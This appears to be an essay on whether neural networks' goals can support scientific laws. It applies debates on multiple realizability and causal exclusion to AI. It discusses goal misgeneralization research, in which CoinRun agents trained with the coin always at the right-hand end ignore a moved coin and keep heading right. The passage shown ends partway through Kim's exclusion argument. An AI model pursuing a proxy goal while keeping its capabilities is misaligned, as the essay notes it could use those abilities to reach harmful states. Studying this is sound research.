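# Can There Be Laws About a Neural Network's Goals? Multiple Realizability, Causal Exclusion and Universality

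## Networks, goals and laws: what the question is

Psychology, biology and economics have their own generalizations. Economists, for example, expect prices to rise when demand rises, and they can state this without referring to atoms. Philosophers call every science other than fundamental physics a *special science*, and for half a century they have argued over whether the generalizations of these sciences are laws in their own right or convenient shorthand for what the physical parts are doing. Trained neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, raise the same question unusually clearly. People often explain what a network does by naming a goal, such as winning a game or getting code to run. The question is whether such explanations could ever amount to laws.

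A *goal-level law* would be a generalization that predicts a network's behavior from its goal, beliefs and abilities, without mentioning its internal parts. It would also support counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened had things been different).

### What a network is made of

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a game screen or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a button press or the next word, through a series of layers that multiply and add numbers. The intermediate numbers are its *activations*, which change with every input while the weights stay the same. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts that together perform an identifiable part of the computation.

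*Training* sets the weights. They start out random, and an algorithm adjusts them slightly, over many examples, in whatever direction improves a score. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward the network collects by acting in an environment. The *random seed* is the number that determines the chance elements of training, including the starting weights, so two runs on the same data with different seeds end in different weights. *Fine-tuning* is further training after the main training, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of examples. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it differs in kind from the training examples, as a night-time photograph would for a network trained only on daylight photographs.

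Nobody writes the rules that a neural network ends up following. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the odd position this puts researchers in. They have the exact weights, can compute the output for any input, and can change any number mid-computation and repeat the experiment perfectly. No biologist has anything like that. Yet knowing all these details does not, in any obvious way, enable researchers to understand or predict the network as a whole.

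### What all sides accept

*Supervenience* is the usual word for dependence between levels, where nothing can differ at the higher level without some difference at the lower level. Karen Bennett's 2025 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two tables, which cannot differ in solidity unless they also differ in their atomic structure. Reductionists and their opponents agree that a network's goals depend on its weights and inputs in the same way. If two networks have identical weights and receive identical inputs, one cannot be trying to reach a coin while the other is trying to do something else.

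The dependence runs one way. Systems that are identical at the lower level must have the same higher-level properties, but systems with the same higher-level properties may differ at the lower level. A *realizer* is the particular lower-level state (weights, activations, a circuit) that makes it true that a given system has a higher-level property, and one property may have several kinds of realizer. Thomas Polger's 2024 entry on multiple realizability, also in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of memory, which is realized by the hippocampus in humans and by quite different structures, called mushroom bodies, in bees. The philosopher Jerry Fodor based his 1974 defense of the special sciences on such cases.

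Supervenience can be refined in two ways, though neither changes who disagrees with whom. First, some properties depend on more than the thing that has them. Bennett points out that a perfect counterfeit has the same ink marks as a dollar bill but isn't a dollar. Someone who thinks goals are like that can add the network's training history and surroundings to the supervenience base. Second, a language model usually picks its next word at random, so its weights and input fix only the probability of each word. Zhang (2026), in *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, extends supervenience to cases in which the lower level fixes only a probability distribution over what happens at the higher level.

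Zhang also asks what would make a higher-level explanation redundant, granting that the higher level depends on the lower. Zhang's answer is that the lower-level account must be able to replace it without loss, preserving the same pattern of what would happen under different conditions, at the same grain. Reconstructing individual outcomes is not enough. Anyone with the weights can run a network on a given game screen and get the exact button press. The two sides disagree about whether this explains why the network behaves the same way across the game's levels.

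### Kinds, and laws with exceptions

Laws need categories that support generalization. Khalidi's 2024 entry on natural kinds in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts categories like "water" and "dog" with "round and green things", which includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. What someone learns about one sample of water is evidence about the next, whereas round green things have nothing else in common. Philosophers call a property like being water *projectible*, and a *kind* is, roughly, a grouping whose members share enough to support such inferences. Whether there can be laws about networks' goals depends a good deal on whether "network with the goal of reaching the coin" is more like "water" or more like "round and green things".

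The traditional model of a law, taken from physics, is a true, universal statement that supports counterfactuals. Hardly anything in the special sciences qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) lists generalizations that have exceptions but are still explanatory, such as that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. Another of its examples is the obvious template for a goal-level law: if a person wants A and believes B to be the best means to it, that person will attempt B. People sometimes don't, so the generalization holds only *ceteris paribus*, other things being equal, but it still supports counterfactuals.

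A well-known worry is that "other things being equal" can absorb any counterexample, reducing the law to "people pursue their goals except when they don't". Many philosophers have concluded that such laws have no testable content. One reply, which the encyclopedia traces to Marc Lange and to James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, is that whether a generalization is a law depends on how stable it is. On this view, universal laws hold under every counterfactual supposition, while the laws of the special sciences hold under a limited range of them. This suits networks because a researcher can state the range in advance and then test it.

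### The agent that went right

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and picks up a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play it from the pixels on the screen. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. A program generated the levels, so memorizing moves didn't help, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the networks still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

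This is an early result with small networks, simple enough that two rival laws for the trained agent fit on two lines:

- The coin law: the agent's goal is to reach the coin, so, other things being equal, it heads for the coin wherever the coin lies.
- The right law: the agent's goal is to get as far right as it can, so, other things being equal, it heads right wherever the coin lies.

The training levels fit both laws. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) write the two goals as reward functions, R for getting the coin and R′ for getting to the right of the level. Because the coin is always at the right-hand end in training, R = R′, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes one maximizes the other. Even a million more levels of the same sort would not distinguish them. The two laws differ only in what they imply the agent would have done if the coin had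 been somewhere else, and a bare summary of the training record does not cover that counterfactual.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this into a definition. A level is non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (here, going right) is also optimal for the true goal (the coin). They then prove that training on a few distinguishing levels may not rule out a policy that pursues only the proxy. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1, α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and training can end with any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues only the proxy loses no reward on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training can therefore end with that policy if α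 ≤ ε, as in the coin experiment, where α was zero.

The theorem concerns what training permits, and the results of actual training can be better. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to produce an agent that found coins anywhere. But in mazes, agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the upper right corner kept using location as a cue until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

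Success rates alone would be misleading evidence about whether the agent's goal is to go right or to get the coin. Armstrong and colleagues' agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that simply cycled through moving right, jumping right and moving down-right. When the trained agent had reached the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, it kept jumping against the wall, as a law that it goes right would predict. In another level it stayed stuck on the left, short of some monsters. To defend the law against that case, one has to say that it holds only when other things are equal, and that here they weren't.

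Another rival, "go to the wall", also fits most of this. Langosco and colleagues tested it by making the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. That favors "go right". But their training method uses two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. In the same test, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. So the actor fits "go right", the critic fits "go to the wall", and neither fits the goal that the reward specified. A law about behavior can describe the actor alone, because only the actor chooses the moves, but the question of what the system as a whole values has two answers.

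"Goal" in this experiment has a behavioral meaning. Langosco and colleagues count a policy as goal-directed when its path is more probable if an agent pursuing one of a set of rewards produced it than if an arbitrary fixed policy did. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, compared with 0.0674 for one that had merely memorized a route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable for larger problems. Goal realists, unlike goal reductionists, would in any case require a state inside the network that plays the part of a goal.

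### Three scopes for a goal-level law

"There are laws about networks' goals" could mean three things of very different strength.

The weakest kind of law covers one network across many situations. The right law is of this kind when read as a claim about a single trained agent, since it covers levels the agent has never seen and doesn't mention weights. Even here the realizer may vary, because different screens produce different activations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes this case, in which one system realizes the same state in different ways at different times, from the more familiar case in which systems built differently share a state.

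A law of middle scope covers a family of networks with a common origin, such as runs of the same training setup with different seeds, or fine-tuned versions of one parent. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across seeds, which is some evidence for a law of this scope. That consistency is not guaranteed to generalize. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) stress in *You Are What You Eat* that training data often leave the solution open, so networks with equally good scores can compute their answers in different ways and diverge on new inputs. The family must also be defined carefully, because if 2% of the training levels are changed, the law that described the original agents no longer describes most of the resulting ones.

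The strongest law would cover every network with the goal in question, whatever its architecture and history. A law this broad would make goals like the kinds of an independent science, but it is also the most likely to be trivial. If "has the goal of going right" just means "goes right whenever it can", the law is true by definition and predicts nothing. Khalidi describes the same circularity in psychology, where a researcher who defines intelligence as whatever IQ tests measure can no longer ask whether the tests are any good. To avoid this, we need a way to tell which networks have the goal without relying on the behavior the law is supposed to predict.

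Evidence for a law of one scope does not automatically support a law of wider scope. One agent could be perfectly predictable from its goal, while agents from other runs of the same training setup followed different rules despite equally good training scores.

### What turns on the answer

If the right law holds over a decent range, an observer can predict what the agent will do in a new level by knowing only which way is right, what stands in the way, and how good the agent is at getting past it. If no such law holds, the observer has to examine the network's internals or run it. Running it always shows what the agent does, but only in situations someone has thought to try, and the interesting failures tend to occur in other situations. The kind of failure also matters because, as Langosco and colleagues note, an agent that has merely lost its abilities can cause accidents, whereas one that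 keeps them and pursues the wrong goal can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold that networks generalize differently because their internal algorithms and representations differ, and therefore that anyone who cares about behavior in new contexts must study that structure. The premise is plausible, and supervenience guarantees something close to it. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone, because many differences in structure might not affect what the network goes on to do.

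Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how much can be established about a policy without examining the network's internals. They consider training in which an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. Whatever its weights, a policy that comes within ε of the best possible result against this adversary is also within ε of optimal for the true goal under any mix of the levels considered. This has the form of a generalization about goals, but it is a mathematical result, and it is general because it assumes that training succeeded. In their experiments, existing methods of this type misgeneralized less than standard training, but still misgeneralized in some cases.

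Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) pairs behavioral tests with probes that decode an agent's beliefs and plans from its activations, then checks whether its actions make sense given them. A researcher might need the internals to find out which goal a network has, and afterwards predict its behavior without them. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues offer the most direct support so far for that possibility. Working mainly with one 32-billion-parameter coding model, they located 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) whose combined output encodes the next step of a programming task, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they copied that encoding from a Python program into a C++ one, the model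 then wrote the same operation in C++, in different words, roughly nine times in ten. Another language model scored the results and gave credit for partial matches, so the rate is somewhat generous. The scope is also the narrowest of the three, since it covers one network over many situations.

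## Multiple realizability: Fodor's case for autonomous laws and Kim's reply

A law covering every network with a given goal would have to hold across circuits that may have little in common. Philosophers faced the same problem in the 1960s, in an argument about pain. A popular theory at the time identified each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state, much as chemists identify water with H2O. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, traces the standard objection to that theory back to a 1967 paper by Hilary Putnam.

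Putnam argued that anyone who identifies pain with a brain state has to find one physical-chemical state that the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Kim calls the underlying assumption the Correlation Thesis: for each psychological kind M there is a single physical kind P such that, as a matter of law, a system has M exactly when it has P. Putnam thought this was empirically false, and later writers argued against it on conceptual grounds. They held that a state is pain because of its role (its typical causes and effects, and its relations to other mental states), and that a description of a role leaves open what fills it. Block (1996) recalls in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* that Putnam and Fodor drew an analogy with computational states, which engineers can build from electronic or mechanical parts.

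Putnam noticed that an opponent could answer his argument by putting all the different brain states under one label, so that being in pain is being in the mammal state *or* the reptile state *or* the octopus state. He said that nobody had to take this seriously but gave no reason, and much of the later dispute is about whether there is a good reason.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, offered a reason and extended the argument from pain to every science above physics. The target was a precise account of what reducing one science to another would involve. Take a law of some special science, S1 → S2, meaning that situations of kind S1 bring about situations of kind S2. Reducing it to physics requires:

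- two *bridge laws*, S1 ↔ P1 and S2 ↔ P2, each linking a term of the special science to a term of physics;
- a physical law, P1 → P2.

The special-science law then follows, because anything in S1 is also in P1, moves from P1 to P2 by physical law, and is then also in S2. The original law is a physical law in different words, and a science reduces to physics when this holds for all its laws.

Fodor argued that it will hardly ever hold:

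1. Bridge laws are laws, so the terms on both sides must pick out kinds.
2. Many kinds in the special sciences have realizers with nothing physically important in common.
3. The only physical term covering all those realizers is therefore a long disjunction, "P1 or P2 or P3...".
4. A disjunction of unlike things is not a physical kind.
5. So the bridge laws do not exist, and the special-science law does not reduce.

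Premise 1 relies on Fodor's notion of a kind. Roughly, a science's kinds are whatever appears in its laws. Many events consist of moving something to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about them, so they don't form a kind. Fodor admitted that this explains one murky notion by another, and that people who disagree about kinds will probably disagree about laws too.

The example for premise 2 is Gresham's law, usually stated as "bad money drives out good". If two kinds of money have the same face value but one is intrinsically worth more, people hoard the more valuable kind and it disappears from circulation. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, mentions Germany in the 1920s, where the introduction of paper money led people to hoard gold. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills,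 and some consist of signing a check, so a physical description covering them all would be, in Fodor's phrase, "wildly disjunctive". Because laws support counterfactuals, the physical term would also have to cover every form of money there could have been, as well as those used in past exchanges.

Fodor supports premise 4 with two ordinary laws, that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis and that friction causes heat. It is also true that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat, but Fodor denies that this combined statement is a law. He concedes that a determined opponent could call it one, but only by giving up the link between laws and kinds.

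Fodor still accepted *token physicalism*, the view that every particular event is a physical event, but he rejected *type physicalism*, the view that every property in the laws of any science is a physical property. The matching position for neural networks is that each instance of an agent pursuing a coin is just a particular computation over its weights, but "pursuing a coin" may not correspond to any single kind of circuit.

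Fodor's picture also explains why special-science laws have exceptions. A law derived from exceptionless bridge laws and physical laws could have none. But if S1 has many realizers, one of them may lead, by exceptionless physical laws, to something that does not realize S2. The lower level then explains the exception, which gives some content to "other things being equal". Someone who defends the law that the CoinRun agent heads right must explain, in terms of its circuits, why it got stuck in one level of the game.

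Fodor thought we would need psychology even if brains were on the outside, because neurology may not contain the categories that psychological generalizations require. He rejected the view that special sciences such as psychology and economics exist only because particles are too small and brains too hidden for us to do the physics. A neural network is about as close to a brain on the outside as we will get, because we can inspect its parts. If we needed higher-level laws only because we had poor access to the parts, we wouldn't need them for networks.

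Fodor anticipated that computers could test the classical unity of science. Machines might one day satisfy psychological descriptions without satisfying any neurological ones, which left the doctrine "at the mercy of progress in the field of computer simulation". Fodor added that nobody had meant it to be refuted by Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, regard today's deep networks as the most plausible artificial realizers of sophisticated mental capacities so far, but grant that proving this for a particular network and capacity would take much more work.

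A law about networks' goals needs less than that, since it compares networks with one another. It still requires deciding which lower level matters. Every network is multiply realizable in the sense that engineers can run the same weights on different chips, but this is uninteresting because they design the chips to produce the same results. The case worth arguing about is when networks with different weights and circuits have the same goal.

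### Kim's jade

Kim accepted that mental states have many realizers but drew almost the opposite conclusion. His example is jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose millions of samples have confirmed that jade is green, but all of them turn out to be jadeite. The samples are excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but they are no evidence about nephrite. "Jade is green" may be true, and it may even support counterfactuals, but it isn't projectible.

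Block gives a medical version of a short proof that mixed categories of this sort must lead to problems. Suppose 50,000 arthritis patients have taken ibuprofen and all of them improved. Each of them is also a person with arthritis or lupus. If the results confirmed that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm what follows from that claim, that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even if none of the patients had lupus. Kim doesn't object to the word "or" as such. Every emerald is African or non-African, and this doesn't undermine the generalization that emeralds are green, because the two groups are alike in the ways that matter.

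Kim applies the same reasoning to pain. On Fodor's account, pain is correlated by law with a disjunction of neural states, one in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. If that disjunction is too mixed to appear in a law, Kim asks, why isn't pain too mixed as well? Suppose psychologists have thoroughly confirmed in humans that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. This generalization holds for humans because of how their brains are wired. Martians are wired differently, so the human data give no reason to expect it to hold for them.

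Block puts the result as a dilemma. If the disjunction is a kind, bridge laws can mention it and pain reduces to it after all. If it isn't, pain isn't a kind either, and there is no general science of pain. Kim prefers the second conclusion. People can still share a *concept* of pain, with agreed criteria for using the word, just as they share a concept of jade, but the concept need not pick out a single property. Kim also has an argument from causal powers, which is close to the causal exclusion argument in the next section.

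What survives is local. Kim's replacement for the Correlation Thesis says that if anything has mental property M, it belongs to some structure type T, and in systems of that type M goes with a particular physical property P as a matter of law:

T → (M ↔ P)

With enough bridge laws like this, a species' psychology reduces to its physiology. On this view, psychology differs from alchemy because its states have physical realizers. But a single psychology of humans, reptiles and Martians would be a conjunction of separate theories, one for each species.

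### Model families as structure types

For networks, T would be an architecture or a model family, and P some internal state or circuit. Under one such restricted bridge law, networks fine-tuned from a certain parent would have the goal of getting code to run exactly when a particular set of attention heads carries a particular signal. Laws about goals would be restricted in the same way, which gives them the middle scope from the previous section. Any wider law would be a set of separate family laws grouped under one name.

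In an imaginary case, testers examine 500 agents from one training setup, all of which head right whatever happens to the coin, and find that every one runs straight through a permeable wall. They then meet an agent with a different architecture and training history that also heads right. By Kim's reasoning, the 500 results may not support a prediction that this agent will go through the wall too, because it may differ from the others as nephrite differs from jadeite.

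It is hard to say how many networks belong to one structure type, since even training runs that differ only in their random seeds may produce different mechanisms. Kim considered the equivalent worry about people, whose brains differ from one another and change with age and injury. He replied that neuroscientists evidently expect enough similarity within a species to justify their research. He also argued that even if each structure type had very few members, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's brain, although studying it might no longer be worthwhile.

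If structure types for networks turned out to be that small, a law might cover only one set of weights. Such a law could still be worth knowing, because developers can copy weights exactly, which nobody can do with a brain, and one set might have millions of running copies.

A worse problem is that, as Kim allows, a single system can realize the same state by different mechanisms. Suppose a network has two ways of finding coins, one for bright levels and one for dark ones. Tests on bright levels then give little reason to trust predictions about dark ones, unless the two mechanisms are relevantly alike. Kim's jade problem can therefore arise within one network, so narrowing the law to a family of networks, or even to an individual network, reduces the risk he describes but doesn't remove it.

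### What unlike realizers might share

Fodor answered Kim in 1997, in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years*. According to Block, one of Fodor's replies was that jade is a closed disjunction and pain an open one. Only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, whereas there could be silicon pains even if there never are any. Block thinks this helps Kim, and I believe he is right, because it is harder to project across an open-ended list than across a list of two.

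Loewer reports another reply, that whether evidence supports a claim depends on how the claim is described. Even when two descriptions apply to exactly the same things, evidence for a claim in one vocabulary may not be evidence for the matching claim in the other. This reply works better for an economist who has never thought about the physics of money than for a tester who knows that all 500 agents came from one setup.

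Fodor's main point was simpler. Whatever Kim's argument implies, there evidently are reliable large-scale regularities whose underlying mechanisms vary widely, and Fodor admitted he had no idea why. That makes it an empirical question whether different realizers behave alike and, if so, in which respects.

Block's answer relies on what he calls the Disney Principle. The laws of nature limit the ways of making anything that fits a given description, so its realizers resemble one another. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but in the real world a thinking thing needs more structure than a teacup has. Selection, learning and deliberate design also produce similarities, though on their own fairly shallow ones. Pens, for example, are alike in not dissolving in ink, but there is no deep science of pens. The interesting cases combine both kinds of influence. Eyes that evolved separately are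 alike because they had to do the same job and few materials are transparent enough for it.

So only some properties should carry over from one realizer to another. Block's best example of one that does comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who studied how animals and people generalize what they learn about one thing to similar things. The probability that they generalize falls roughly exponentially with distance in an abstract space of similarity, both for pigeons judging colors and for people learning Morse code. Shepard also showed that, given simple assumptions about the environment, a good engineer would build in this curve, and Block would expect to find it even in an artificial intelligence. Quirks of the mechanism shouldn't be expected to carry over. For example, some people who have lost a hand feel touches on the cheek as touches on the missing hand, because the areas for the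 face and hand are adjacent in the human sensory cortex, but there is no reason to expect this in a Martian. Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on which property one wants to project.

That seems a better way to think about networks than asking for a yes-or-no answer on whether "has goal G" is a kind. Any network that reliably finds coins in random places must somehow register where the coin is, whatever its circuits. Which yellow objects it might mistake for a coin is more likely to vary from network to network.

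But the most useful goal-level laws concern new situations, and training applies no pressure in situations that never come up. No reward in CoinRun favored going right when the coin was elsewhere. Selection therefore can't explain why different agents would agree there, so the explanation has to come from constraints such as the architecture, the learning algorithm and the structure of the task. Block thinks constraints can explain this kind of agreement, because they produce similarities even in features that nothing selected for, but he says we don't know how strong they are in the case of minds.

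Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, expects natural selection to make the realizers of a function more varied. Selection acts on structures through their effects, so it can't favor one structure over another with the same effects, and different structures accumulate over time. Competition speeds this up, since every successful adaptation changes the environment for everything else. "All genes are made of DNA" seemed true until biologists found viruses with RNA genes, and Rosenberg counts prions, proteins that pass on their shape, as a further exception. On this view, a generalization linking a function to its mechanism holds only temporarily.

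The point about blindness applies almost exactly to training. An algorithm that scores only outputs gives the same score to any two networks with the same outputs on the training data. It may still reach some solutions far more easily than others, which is Block's point again. The point about competition applies less well. The weights don't change once training stops, so a true law about one model stays true until somebody retrains the model. Claims about how networks in general encode a goal are more likely to become false, because developers keep changing the designs.

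### Which differences count

Rosenberg was replying to the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who argued in 2000 that multiple realization is much less common in nature than most philosophers assume. Shapiro and Thomas Polger later developed similar doubts in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), and McGrath and Russin count them among the thesis's staunchest opponents. On the test that Rosenberg attributes to Shapiro, physically different realizers count as one if they all do the job because of the same causal feature, and the higher-level kind then reduces to that feature. Two eyes made of different tissue are not a case of multiple realization if both form images with a lens, but a camera eye and an insect's compound eye are a better candidate.

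The test rules out many apparent differences between networks. If two neurons in the same layer are swapped, along with all their connections, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same. Networks that differ only in this way have the same realizer. An agent that finds coins by their color does have a different realizer from one that finds them by their shape, and the two will behave differently if someone paints a coin blue. Realizers should therefore be counted by mechanism, because comparing raw weights greatly overstates how many a goal has.

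Shapiro saw a dilemma here for the special sciences. If the realizers share the relevant feature, the higher-level kind reduces to it. If they don't, there may be nothing general to say about the kind except what is true by definition, such as that eyes see. Rosenberg doubts that reduction is so bad, and it plainly isn't for goal-level laws, which would be just as true and useful if every network with the goal had the same circuit. The threat to these laws is that networks with the same goal may have different mechanisms and therefore behave differently.

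One can cheat on this test by describing the mechanisms too loosely. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by their function, so different species can share a brain state despite physical differences, and multiple realization largely disappears. McGrath and Russin object that to include artificial networks, one would have to define a brain area by its function alone. The "brain area" would then have many realizers of its own, so multiple realization would reappear one level down. Similarly, if we define a "goal circuit" as whatever part of a network encodes its goal, every network with a goal will have one, so finding these circuits doesn't show that the networks share a mechanism.

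### What lower levels explain

Some defenders of the special sciences held not only that these sciences have their own laws, but also that lower-level explanations of the same events are bad or aren't explanations at all. Putnam's example was a board with a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam thought the shapes explain this and a long account of the particles doesn't.

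Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that an explanation with more detail than the listener wanted is still an explanation. The geometric explanation has breadth, since it covers pegs of any rigid material, and the particle-level explanation has depth. Scientists want both, and Sober sees no objective rule for ranking them. The two also don't compete as hypotheses. Someone can believe both that a network went right because of its goal and that it went right because of a certain circuit, if the circuit realizes the goal.

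Sober is also unpersuaded by Fodor's objection to disjunctions. If each realizer of S1 leads by law to some realizer of S2, and we have the complete list of realizers, then the higher-level law follows. Sober doubts that the "or" in this derivation leaves anything unexplained. The law that water boils above 100°C, for example, is a law about 101°C or 102°C or any higher temperature.

The part of Sober's paper that matters most for networks deals with laws that give only probabilities. Let P be a higher-level property, such as having a certain goal, and Q a kind of behavior. Suppose P has two possible realizers, A1 and A2. Then

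Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A1) × Pr(A1 | P) + Pr(Q | A2) × Pr(A2 | P)

The probability in the higher-level law is an average over the realizers, weighted by how common each one is. In Sober's example, each cigarette contains one of two carcinogens, one more dangerous than the other, so the risk from smoking depends on which cigarettes people smoke.

The probability in a goal-level law could depend on how common each mechanism is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 90% of the networks with a certain goal have mechanism A1 and pursue the goal in a new setting 95% of the time, while the other 10% have A2 and do so only 40% of the time. The law's probability is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 89.5%. If half of the next generation of networks have A2, it drops to 67.5%, even though the goal and both mechanisms are unchanged. Sober doubts that such a statement is a law if laws have to hold at all times.

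This also lets researchers measure whether Kim's worry applies. The jade problem arises when the probabilities for A1 and A2 differ, or when nobody knows whether they do. If they are equal, the mixture doesn't matter, and results from networks with one mechanism are a guide to networks with the other. Researchers have to check this for each kind of behavior, as Block's view would suggest, since the probabilities might be equal for behavior around walls but not around monsters.

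### Two senses of autonomy

Loewer distinguishes two claims people make when they call the special sciences autonomous. The modest claim is that a special science has its own concepts and evidence, and that economists, for example, can establish a law without knowing how physics makes it true. The ambitious claim is that a special-science law is a further fact about the world, which the physical facts and laws do not determine. Loewer reads Fodor as making the ambitious claim, and recounts a story Fodor liked to tell, in which God gives the angels a list of psychological laws and lets them choose any physics that will implement them.

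Loewer objects that an irreducible law would make no difference. He imagines two worlds with exactly the same physical facts and laws, where Gresham's law is an irreducible law in only one of them. Since the physics is the same, the same people hoard the same coins in both worlds. Physics also settles what would have happened under any supposition compatible with its laws, so the same counterfactuals hold for those suppositions. Economists in both worlds would gather the same evidence and make the same predictions.

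The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers an example that seems to call for one. In the early eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. A physical account of every conception would yield the totals, but the pattern would still look like a giant coincidence. R. A. Fisher's explanation by natural selection removes that impression. Loewer agrees that Kitcher has noticed something real, but replies that if the pattern already follows from the physics, adding a law can't make it less of a coincidence.

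The argument is at least as strong for networks. If two networks had the same weights and the same inputs, but an irreducible goal-level law governed only one of them, no experiment could tell which one. Any goal-level law worth looking for must therefore be autonomous in the modest sense, meaning that it is true because of what the circuits do but can be used by someone who has never looked at them. This doesn't explain why different circuits should follow the same law, which the later section on universality addresses.

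Loewer allows one difference between the two worlds. Perhaps Gresham's law would still have held if the laws of physics had been Newtonian. Nobody can change the physics to find out, but a researcher can do something similar one level up with networks, by training a different architecture and checking whether the law about the goal still holds.

Even if laws about goals are modestly autonomous, that doesn't justify ignoring the circuits. McGrath and Russin distinguish two kinds of autonomy. *Ontological* autonomy means that mental kinds are not identical with kinds of brain state, while *methodological* autonomy means that researchers can and must study the mind without studying the brain. They think multiple realizability supports ontological autonomy, given plausible premises such as Fodor's about disjunctions, but not methodological autonomy, although people on both sides have assumed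 that it supports both. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn dismissed neural networks as, at best, implementations of the symbolic systems that psychologists should really study. Bechtel and Mundale reasoned in the opposite direction, arguing that multiple realization must be false because neuroscience has obviously helped psychology.

McGrath and Russin's counterexample is chess. People play it with wooden pieces, on computers, or with coconuts in the sand, and no physical property makes something a pawn. A student of pawn strategy can ignore what the pawns are made of, but only because the student already knows the rules. Someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game would benefit from noticing that all the pieces in the front row are the same size and shape, since this suggests that they all move in the same way. This clue is useful when it is present, even though a game played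 with coconuts might lack it.

People studying a trained network's goal are like the spectator who doesn't know the rules. Moving the coin was one way to learn the CoinRun agent's goal. They could also look inside the agent for a signal that tracks the coin and test whether changing that signal changes the agent's path. Even if a second agent encoded the same goal in an entirely different way, the evidence about the first would be just as good.

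## Causal exclusion: whether a goal can cause anything its circuits do not

If a researcher changes a signal inside an agent and the agent then takes a different path, the signal is a cause of the path. Kim argued that the agent's goal can't also be a cause unless the goal and the signal are the same thing. On his view, if the two are different, "it went right because going right was its goal" only loosely describes what the circuits did, and a law about goals would describe a pattern that goals do not help cause.

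### Kim's argument

Kim set out the argument in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and revised it in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, reconstruct the later version. Its main premises concern mental properties in general:

1. Supervenience: anything with a mental property also has some physical property that guarantees it (its physical base).
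2. Distinctness: no mental property is identical with a physical property.
3. Physical closure: if a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time.
4. Exclusion: no event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination.
5. No systematic overdetermination: a mental property and its physical base do not overdetermine their effects.

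The usual example of overdetermination is a firing squad, where two bullets arrive together and either alone would have killed the victim. Kim takes such cases to involve two separate causal chains that meet at one effect. A mental property and its base aren't separate in this way, because the base guarantees the property.

Suppose that a person's thirst causes their hand to move toward a glass. By premise 1, the thirst has a physical base, a brain state that is sufficient for the movement. By premise 2, the thirst and the brain state are two different things, and by premise 5, the movement doesn't have two sufficient causes, as a death by firing squad does. Premise 4 then allows only one of them to be a cause. Premise 3 rules out dropping the brain state, so the thirst didn't cause the movement. The same argument applies if thirst is said to cause only other mental states, such as a decision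 to drink, because Kim argues that one mental state can bring about another only by bringing about its physical base. The conclusion is *epiphenomenalism*, the view that mental properties exist but have no effects.

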